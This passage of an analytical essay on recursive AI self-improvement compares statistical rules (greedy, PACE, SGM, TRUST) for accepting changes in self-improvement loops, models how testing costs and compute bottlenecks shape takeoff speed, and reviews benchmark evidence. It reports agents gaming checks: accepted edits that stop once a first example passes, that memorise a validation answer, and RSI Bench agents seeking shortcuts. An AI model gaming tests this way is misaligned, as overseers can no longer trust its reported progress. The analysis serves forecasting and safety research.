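ZayxShawn first planted a harmful instruction that the loop could remove. On grade-school mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 57 points under both PACE and the greedy rule, but PACE used 18% fewer evaluations. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 74 points under PACE and 54 under the greedy rule, although the greedy results varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. When the planted instruction did less damage, the gain was 18 points under the greedy rule and 14 under PACE, even though a sixth of the changes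 the greedy rule accepted were harmful.

The greedy rule did worse when there was no large improvement to find. It accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to improve accuracy on separate questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points on average, while the largest had no net change. PACE accepted almost no changes, and accuracy barely moved. With only three runs per model, the size of the loss is uncertain, but the formula does predict a loss when the test is noisy and most changes don't help.

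### A rule that tolerates some losses

The TRUST rule, from Gao, Qi and Cui's *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), is more permissive than SGM. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptable, rather than the chance of accepting even one. It also counts a change as unacceptable only if the change lowers the true score by at least a set tolerance (10 points in the main experiments).

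In each round, the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same randomly chosen examples. TRUST keeps a betting score as PACE does, but bets against the hypothesis that the candidate is at least 10 points worse. It accepts the candidate when the score reaches 1/α<sub>t</sub>, where

α<sub>t</sub> = min(α<sub>max</sub>, ρ<sub>t</sub> × *B*<sub>t</sub> × (*R* + 1))

Here *B*<sub>t</sub> is the remaining error budget, which starts at 0.30, ρ<sub>t</sub> is the fraction of that remainder available in this round, *R* is the number of changes accepted so far, and α<sub>max</sub> is a fixed upper limit. By default, ρ<sub>t</sub> divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds. A language model then reads the proposed change and the run's history, and raises or lowers ρ<sub>t</sub> before the test begins. TRUST also applies a slightly stricter standard to examples that the loop may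 have used before.

With the default fraction in a 30-round run, α<sub>t</sub> is 0.01 in the first round, so the betting score has to reach 100. This threshold falls to 50 after one accepted change and to 33 after two. Ties count slightly in the candidate's favour because they are evidence against a 10-point loss. In the first round, five wins and 35 ties would be enough, whereas PACE would need eight wins.

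Gao and colleagues compared the rules on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several articles), DROP (reading comprehension) and APPS (programming), with two models. They repeated every combination five times, with 30 rounds per run. Every rule could use up to 40 validation examples per round from a pool of 200, or at most 1,200 over a run. They measured the true results on another 300 examples that the loops never used. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark and includes two versions of SGM based on different statistical bounds.

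| Rule | Final gain | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM (Hoeffding bound) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM (Bernstein bound) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST almost eliminated bad acceptances, but its average final gain was only 1.2 points higher than the greedy rule's. The standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points if the runs were independent, so the two rules may be equally good on average. The greedy rule also gained more than PACE in four of the six combinations. The greedy rule's disadvantage was clearest on HotpotQA, where it finished 3.7 points behind TRUST with one model and 7.1 with the other.

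SGM made almost no progress because its rule is designed to prevent every mistake, and 40 examples are far too few for that standard of evidence. By the Hoeffding formula that Wu and colleagues give, a candidate would need a measured gain of about 32 points to pass in the first round and 52 points in the thirtieth.

TRUST accepted only 14% of the changes that would have helped, yet it had the highest average gain. A few large repairs probably account for this. Gao and colleagues gave the initial harness deliberate weaknesses, such as an instruction to answer every HotpotQA question with the first title shown. Correcting such an instruction can add many points at once, so missing most of the smaller improvements reduces the total gain only slightly. A harness without obvious faults would offer fewer repairs of this kind.

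TRUST needed some tolerance for losses to succeed. On HotpotQA with one of the models, it accepted no changes when the tolerance was zero. With a tolerance of 10 points, the average final gain was 11.58 points, and 10% of accepted changes brought no improvement. Raising the tolerance to 15 points increased that share to 58% but left the average gain almost the same, at 11.59 points. However, the score fell by as much as 5.3 points along the way, compared with 0.02 points at the lower tolerance.

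Some of the greedy rule's mistakes caused large losses. In round 17 of one programming run, the language model proposed that the agent stop work once its program appeared to pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, the change raised four scores and lowered two, and the average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%. The greedy rule accepted the change, but on the 300 separate problems the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One program written after the change worked for the first example, a year made up of whole weeks, but failed for years with days left over. Such losses can build up over many rounds, because each harmful change becomes part of the version that later candidates have to beat.

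Reusing examples made the greedy rule even less reliable. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 examples both to suggest changes and to test them. The gain measured on those examples rose to 24.4 points, but on separate questions it peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent was 2.2 points worse than when it started. One accepted change stored the answer to a validation question about a Lady Gaga album. The agent then got that question right, but it also retrieved the stored answer for an unrelated question containing the word "album" and left out an article it needed.

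## How would costly evaluation change the speed of a takeoff?

Expensive tests can slow a takeoff without preventing it. If a self-improvement loop's testing capacity grows faster than the cost of the tests it needs, progress will still accelerate, but from a lower starting speed. If the cost grows faster, each step will take longer than the one before, even while capability keeps rising.

### A model in which testing sets the pace

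The following model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured its exponents, and it assumes that good candidates are always available, so that testing is the only limit. Let *A* be the system's capability, on a scale where every doubling counts as the same amount of progress. As *A* grows:

- the capacity for testing grows as *A*<sup>γ</sup>
- the length of the tasks, and with it the cost of a rollout, grows as *A*<sup>λ</sup>
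- the typical gain from a good change, as a proportion of *A*, shrinks as *A*<sup>−β</sup>

Suppose the loop confirms every gain at the same statistical power, and the noise in its scores stays the same. By the inverse-square relation, the number of rollouts in a test grows as *A*<sup>2β</sup>, so the cost of a test grows as *A*<sup>λ + 2β</sup>. Dividing the capacity by this cost gives the number of tests the loop can run each month, which changes as *A*<sup>γ − λ − 2β</sup>. Each successful test also adds a smaller gain than before, by a factor of *A*<sup>−β</sup>. Multiplying the two gives

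growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>γ − λ − 3β</sup>

A loop that tolerates noise can use small tests of a fixed size. If its average change does no harm, the expected gain per test falls with the square of the typical gain, so

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>γ − λ − 2β</sup>

Growth accelerates only if the exponent is positive. If the exponent is zero, *A* doubles at regular intervals. If it is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last, though *A* never stops growing.

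Suppose that with every doubling of *A*, the capacity for testing also doubles (γ = 1) and rollouts become 41% more expensive (λ = 0.5). If the typical gain falls by 7% per doubling (β = 0.1), verifying the same proportional progress costs 1.74 times as much. The capacity has doubled, so growth speeds up by 15%. If the typical gain falls by 16% per doubling instead (β = 0.25), the cost rises 2.38 times and growth slows by 16%. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

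| Fall in typical gain per doubling | Acceptance rule | Exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Confirm every gain | +0.20 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 16% | Confirm every gain | −0.25 | 19% longer | 24.6 years |
| 16% | Tolerate noise | 0 | the same | 10 years |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to 7.7 years, at which point the formula predicts infinite capability. Some other limit would slow progress before then, such as the minimum duration of a test. By Forethought's result, such a minimum rules out infinite capability in finite time.

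Small differences in the exponents have large effects. With these values of γ and λ, a loop that confirms every gain accelerates if the typical gain falls by less than about 11% per doubling. For a loop that tolerates noise, the limit is about 16%. Nobody knows how fast gains really fall that precisely, so the model can't predict whether a takeoff would accelerate.

### Slower growth, a later start, or no acceleration

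A uniform increase in the cost of testing lowers the growth rate but does not change the exponent. If every test in the accelerating case cost twice as much, progress would still accelerate, but each doubling would take twice as long and the predicted asymptote would move from 7.7 years to about 15.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement compound over later development cycles, and below 1 they fade. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing this number. Fast progress therefore doesn't imply that the number is above 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.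 In the accelerating case above, the growth rate rises by only 15% per doubling, which would be hard to see in noisy data.

In this model, better test design also changes the loop's speed but not its exponent. Suppose the loop with an exponent of −0.25 found a way to test with a hundredth of the resources. It would initially grow a hundred times as fast. Although its growth would slow continually, it would complete about 27 doublings, in a little over five years, before its growth rate fell back to what it was before the improvement.

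Testing delays the start of a takeoff when a developer has to do the work once, before the loop can run. For example, writing a large collection of long tasks might take two years. The takeoff would then start two years later but proceed at the same speed, unless the loop outgrows the collection and the developer has to write another.

Testing stops acceleration only if it lowers the exponent to zero or below and keeps it there. The exponent can change as a loop runs, so a loop might accelerate while its gains are large and its tasks are short, then slow down once the remaining gains become small.

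### The growing supply of chips

Testing capacity also grows for reasons outside the self-improvement loop, because developers can buy more chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing 2.5-fold a year. In November, it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch expects that pace to slow.

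In the earlier example, the typical gain halves and the cost of a rollout doubles, so a loop that confirms every gain needs sixteen times the funds for the same progress. If testing gets a constant share of a supply that grows 2.5-fold a year, a sixteenfold increase takes about three years. At 4.6-fold a year, it takes about 1.8 years. A loop that tolerates noise needs only an eightfold increase, which takes 2.3 years at the slower growth rate and 1.4 years at the faster one.

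In the exponent model, growth from outside the loop keeps a slowing loop from stalling. When the exponent is negative, the pace settles at

doublings of *A* per year = (doublings of outside capacity per year) / |exponent|

If outside capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles 1.3 times a year. At an exponent of −0.25, the loop would speed up from one doubling a year towards about five, so testing would probably no longer limit it. At an exponent of −4, which matches the sixteenfold example if better software adds no capacity, the loop would settle at one doubling every three years.

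Longer tasks could use up most of this new capacity. On METR's earlier trend, rollouts at the limit of the leading models' abilities need about four to seven times as many tokens each year. The more recent trend, with task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, implies five to ten times as many. The 4.6-fold growth in capacity would roughly cover the slower trend but not the faster one, with little left to detect smaller gains. Agents that need fewer tokens for the same work would reduce the capacity required, and a developer that now spends little on testing could spend a larger share.

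None of this growth is available to a software intelligence explosion, which has to make do with existing chips.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs both cognitive labour and compute for experiments. Automating it would multiply the labour while the compute stayed the same, so the acceleration depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Much of the debate over software intelligence explosions is about this question, which is closely related to sample size, although sample size itself rarely comes up.

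Economists often combine two such inputs in a production function. If *K* is compute and *L* is labour, the resulting research effort is

*F* = (*aK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *a* is the weight on compute, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of *a*<sup>1/ρ</sup>*K*, and beyond some point additional researchers would mostly be waiting for experiments to finish.

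Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses equal weights to work out how high the ceiling would be. The table gives the speed of software progress as a multiple of the starting speed, with compute held constant:

| ρ | σ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
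| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |

Researchers at Epoch cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold, as the last row shows.

A low σ would do more than limit the speed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, place the production function inside an equation for algorithmic progress:

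rate of improvement in *A* = *c* × *A*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*<sup>*p*</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *c* is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and *p* is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some effort. Better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, so *L* grows with *A*. The conditions for explosive growth are then:

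- φ + *p* > 1, if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − *a*)*p* > 1, if σ equals 1
- φ > 1, if σ is below 1

Suppose φ is 0.3, *p* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5. The sum is 1.1 in the first condition, so growth explodes, and 0.7 in the second, so growth slows. If σ is below 1, *F* can't rise above its ceiling, and growth can explode only if each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

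Evaluation enters both models as part of *K*, the compute for research. In both, an experiment uses the same resources whether the expected gain is large or small, so the models leave out the inverse-square relation. φ may still reflect its effects, because φ covers everything that makes progress harder. An estimate of φ from past data already includes any past increase in the resources needed for testing. Subtracting a separate penalty for small gains would count that increase twice, unless the resources needed are about to grow faster than before.

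### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Davidson gives several reasons not to apply estimates of σ from manufacturing to AI research. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also tend to cover short periods, and σ comes out closer to 1 over longer ones, because firms reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks.

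The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. Statistically, making researchers smarter may be the best way to replace testing with thinking. Smarter researchers can't reduce the number of rollouts needed to confirm a given small gain, but they can propose ideas with larger gains, and an idea that brings twice the gain needs only a quarter of the rollouts.

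Davidson suggests that researchers with plenty of time to think could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them early. Smaller experiments can save far more than early stopping, but they are more likely to mislead when gains are small.

Davidson's most important argument may be that compute matters only because experiments need it, and better algorithms reduce how much each experiment needs. If training a model to a given level of capability takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. Research labor and the number of experiments then both grow during a software intelligence explosion, and neither has to limit the other.

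A sceptic could reply that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't let a developer run more of these experiments, because the developer would use the added efficiency to train more capable models with the same compute. In the exponent model, this is a disagreement about γ. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and the loop can keep testing at a fixed level of capability, γ is 1. If it has to test near the frontier, γ is 0, and growth slows whenever tasks get longer or gains get smaller.

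Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If algorithmic progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence that small experiments have been enough so far. It is weaker evidence that they would be enough in a period when the typical gain is smaller than the usual difference between small-scale and full-scale results.

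A commenter on Davidson's article objects to the production function itself because it treats its inputs symmetrically, so a low σ also implies that extra compute can make a fixed workforce only a few times faster. By that logic, AI companies with their present staff would progress only about four times as fast with modern chips as with one person using an abacus.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, slightly below the 0 that Eth and Davidson assumed in Forethought's original analysis. Bottlenecks would then have little effect early in an explosion but a large one later. In the table, ρ = −0.2 reduces the speed by about two-thirds with 1,000 times the labour, and by more than nine-tenths with 100,000 times. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, could increase at least 100,000-fold within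 a year on existing hardware.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that a company chooses the cheapest mix of research compute and staff for the effort it wants. The elasticity then shows up in how the mix responds to prices:

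ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Here *H* is the number of employees, *w* is their wage and *r* is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. This suggests they were using compute in place of people. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data.

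In a second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

*E* = *x* × (research compute) / (training compute)

The factor *x* is larger when researchers can learn about big models from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, for instance, *x* is 1,000. The price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper. The rising share of spending on compute now looks like companies paying more for something they can't replace. In this version, σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

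The two estimates conflict because one is based on testing an idea having become cheaper and the other on it having become more expensive. A dollar bought far more computation in 2024 than in 2014, but a smaller fraction of a frontier training run. We can't tell from the data which of these matters to a researcher. If the first version were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed completely, which favours the second version. However, the second version is based on poorer data. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3 in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

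The inverse-square relation could enter the second model through *x*. Whitfill and Wu treat *x* as constant, in which case its value doesn't affect whether growth explodes. But if gains shrink and each comparison needs more training runs with different seeds, a company can test fewer ideas with the same compute. A falling *x* would lower the ceiling over time, though better extrapolation from small models would raise it.

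### How strong is the feedback loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, approach the question without choosing a value for σ. Their paper, which first appeared in July 2026, asks when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product:

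(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The paper estimates the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The paper estimates the response of capability to algorithms at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

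The best available estimate is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity wasn't clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that report, but even if it were accurate, the gain would be only 9% per point. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the loop could cross the threshold later.

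In this model, experiments are an input to research, alongside human labour and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. If AI capability and experimental compute are strong complements, gains in capability will raise research effort by less as experiments become scarce. The paper describes the existing evidence, from Whitfill and Wu, as inconclusive.

Another formula in the paper gives a rough limit on how much of the R&D budget can go to experiments if the loop is to sustain an acceleration. It sets the response of research effort to capability equal to the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by an exponent for the value of smarter researchers compared with more of them. The paper puts that exponent between 0.15 and 0.3, based on studies it calls out of date. At 0.3, about half of all R&D spending would have to go on running AI researchers to reach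 the 15% threshold, so the loop couldn't sustain an acceleration if experiments and human staff took more than half. At 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. Epoch has estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, although that category covers much more than testing finished ideas, and companies have since begun to spend far more on AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues mention the cost of verification directly when they discuss "growth spurts". They expect AI to help more with work that is cheap to verify, such as making models run faster, than with work that is expensive to verify, such as designing new architectures. Suppose the compute costs of two necessary processes add up, so that overall efficiency *A* follows

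1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

If the two processes start out equally efficient and AI makes the one that is cheap to test a hundred times more efficient, overall efficiency only about doubles. Further progress then depends almost entirely on the process that is expensive to test, so uneven testing costs could end an acceleration that had looked self-sustaining.

The paper's appendix considers algorithms that work only in large training runs. Developers have little reason to look for an algorithm they lack the compute to validate, so a self-improvement loop with fixed compute might concentrate on methods that improve small runs. Rapid self-improvement could continue, though it would differ from past progress, which came while training runs were growing.

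Cunningham and colleagues list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against an acceleration, but METR, writing about the same paper, says an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

### Is it ideas or tests that are scarce?

A testing bottleneck matters only if the self-improvement loop produces ideas worth testing. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. In this model, the agent quickly finds the improvements within its reach, and further searching then yields very little.

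The nanoGPT speedrun offers some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 of labour per 1% speedup. A training run in that contest uses only about a fifth of a chip-hour, so the agents were probably limited by a lack of ideas rather than by the cost of testing them.

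Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave recent models the harder task of discovering a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best results reached 15% of the human technique's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The target was a single technique, so the result may not be typical, but it also suggests that agents currently have more trouble finding large improvements than confirming small ones. Better agents could reverse that, because they would have more ideas worth testing while each test would cost the same.

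### What sceptics and optimists disagree about

Of the sceptics, Nathan Lambert comes closest to an argument about testing. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he expects AI to become central to AI research but thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's test loss, while a leading model has to be good at many things. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert also says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. If so, most of the work goes into small gains that are expensive to detect, and each gain needs further tests to check that nothing else got worse.

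Lambert's other frictions are mostly about coordination. Thousands of copies of similar models will tend to have the same ideas, and people will still decide who gets the chips. But Lambert also expects the time needed to run experiments to be one of the final bottlenecks, and illustrates the limits of parallel work with Amdahl's law. The same law applies to tests. If they take up a share *s* of a loop's elapsed time, and AI makes everything else *N* times as fast, the whole loop speeds up by

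1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

With tests at 20% of the time, the loop can never become more than five times as fast unless the tests themselves get shorter.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, citing sharply diminishing returns, ideas that are harder to find, and the exponentially growing resources needed to maintain the pace. Those resources include compute for experiments, but the argument is mainly about finding improvements, not distinguishing them from noise. Naam's figure is more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' example, where the loop has more than half the required strength. Most of the gap could come from the assumed effect of AI on productivity. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that researchers become 1.3 to 1.6 times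 as productive, instead of four times as in the example.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI could keep extracting more progress from a fixed stock of compute and data over many orders of magnitude. In a November 2026 debate moderated by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance within three years because the evidence for it is weak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research to come first, probably in 2027, and thinks the resulting acceleration would soon remove current weaknesses such as the need for so much data. Experiments could be one reason the feedback loop would die out, but Erdil's argument doesn't depend on them.

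Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, expects superintelligence by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites measured acceleration at AI companies, but its main argument is an analogy with mathematics. AI has solved famous math problems by combining persistence with a wide knowledge of existing ideas, without inventing new fields. Patel thinks this approach suits AI research even better, because developers care whether a method works, not whether it deepens anyone's understanding.

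Cindy Wu objected that researchers first have to define a metric that captures what they want and that a model can't exploit. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that such metrics exist. Patel calls the loss on text held out from training "extremely verifiable", and other tests could measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel adds that good methods tend to help in many areas. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, was developed to improve translation but also works for images.

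This answers the objection that nobody can tell what counts as progress, but not the objection that finding out is expensive. Checking a proof once is enough, but measuring the effect of a small change to a training method takes several training runs. Patel's team compared training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data had contributed more to progress. Patel estimates that the computing for this comparison cost somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000.

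## Has AI progressed more slowly where testing is costly?

If the cost of testing slows AI progress, progress should be fastest where one quick check shows whether a result is right, and slowest where each test is long and noisy. The record for 2026 only partly fits this prediction. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and in finding security flaws, and agents are still poor at improving pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. But several fields with quick, exact checks show no acceleration.

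### Proofs that a computer can check

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

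Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules and gives the same verdict every time, so the variance in the power formula is zero and one successful check is enough. Several groups checked this proof independently, but they did so to guard against faulty software, not random error. People also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but the statement is far shorter than the proof and doesn't change between attempts.

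The search for a proof can still depend heavily on luck. If one attempt in a thousand produces a correct proof, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. Now suppose that one edit in a thousand improves an agent by 1 point and the rest do nothing. If each edited version and the original disagree on 10% of tasks, and the threshold is strict enough to account for a thousand candidates, testing them all takes about 24 million rollouts.

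Some mathematical results are even easier to check. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge found with Claude Fable. The conjecture held that a function built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its derivatives meet a simple condition. The counterexample is a list of polynomials, and anyone with algebra software can confirm that they meet the condition and that two different inputs give the same output, which rules out an inverse.

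### The public record of discoveries

METR's note, published in August, looks for changes in the rate of public discoveries around January 2026. The fields it covers differ in how people check a result:

| Field | How people check a result | Pace in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Reproduce the flaw | Much faster |
| Open mathematical problems | Check the proof once | Somewhat faster by August |
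| MIPLIB (a library of hard optimisation problems) | Put the solution into the equations | No faster |
| Hutter Prize (compressing a fixed text) | Unpack the file and count the bytes | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix multiplication (best proved limit on the work needed) | Check the proof once | No faster |
| Stockfish | Play many thousands of games | No faster |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Average several training runs | Unclear |
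| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training an image classifier) | Average many very short training runs | Unclear |

In both fields that sped up, results are easy to check. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. But easy checking may have encouraged many minor findings. In the data-transfer tool cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has also grown much more slowly than the number reported.

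In mathematics, METR found that people had used AI to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, and considered this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is stronger now, since the Riemann hypothesis appears on three of those lists. Counting papers would be less informative. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no sign that papers contain more results than before.

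Easy checking clearly isn't enough by itself to speed up progress. A better solution to a MIPLIB problem takes little work to verify, yet the rate of improvement has not risen since the waves of 2019 and 2020. Progress on the compression prize and on the bound for the matrix-multiplication exponent can also be checked exactly, and it has not accelerated either. These fields may have few improvements left within reach. The matrix-multiplication bound fell from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but the six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024.

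Stockfish fits the prediction better. An outside tester plays 20,000 games between each development build and a fixed opponent. That is too few to confirm a tiny change but plenty to track the engine's overall progress. Stockfish gains about 50 Elo a year, and that rate hasn't increased. Its developers have credited a language model in only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster. They can test speedups by timing the program directly.

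The record includes few fields where testing takes a lot of resources. As METR points out, validation usually takes few resources when a single number measures progress. Stockfish games and nanoGPT runs need repeating, but each takes minutes or less. Testing a new way to train a large model takes far longer.

### Research tasks on a fixed budget

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a Scale AI benchmark that comes closer to costly testing. Its 45 tasks come from ten areas of AI research, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and making models run more efficiently. Each task starts from a working baseline. The agent can edit code, train models and run a validation script as often as it likes, within a fixed time limit and at most 12 hours of computing on an H100 chip. A hidden test then scores the final submission.

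The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the score is 71%. Each of 13 models made three attempts at every task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. On the pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

Yi and Gosai report these averages without margins of error. If a model's scores on repeated attempts at the same task have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of its 135 attempts has a run-to-run standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The top two models could then easily be in the wrong order. The low pre-training scores are harder to attribute to luck, because all 13 models had them.

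Differences in how much compute testing takes could explain part of the pattern. On a pre-training task, an agent has to train a model to see whether an edit helped. If each training run takes one chip-hour, the whole budget allows a single comparison with six runs of each version. That comparison can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least 1.6 times the standard deviation between random seeds. An agent trying to speed up a finished model can time hundreds of versions on the same budget. Agents made real progress on infrastructure tasks, but they also made progress on post-training, where tests are often noisy too.

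Other evidence favours a lack of research skill as the explanation. Yi and Gosai report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. An agent that stops with much of its budget left isn't limited by how many tests it can run. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier. The difference is probably real, since it is about two standard errors on the assumption above, and more testing compute can't explain it because both models had the same budget. A better researcher could still learn more from each test, so skill and testing cost aren't entirely separate explanations.

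The scoring also makes pre-training look worse than it may be. On a task measured by loss, a perfect score is a loss of zero, which no language model can reach because text is never fully predictable. Closing 6.2% of the gap from the nanoGPT contest's target of 3.28 would bring the loss to about 3.08. In the students' experiment, a 2% cut in training steps changed the loss by only 0.0037. A score of 6.2% on such a task could therefore be a large improvement, even though it would be a small one on a task with an attainable maximum.

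Developers may also have limited some models' performance on these tasks. METR's note on discoveries quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes measures that make the model less useful for building pre-training pipelines. If Fable 5.2 has similar limits, its scores partly reflect them. Those limits wouldn't explain the low scores of other companies' models.

Results from inside AI companies are also mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs an internal test of how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Timing a program is quick and precise, so fast progress on this test fits the testing argument. But Anthropic also reported that Claude's success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage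 points in six months, to 76%. That fits the argument less well, because such tasks are presumably harder to grade.

### Other reasons why checkable fields advance

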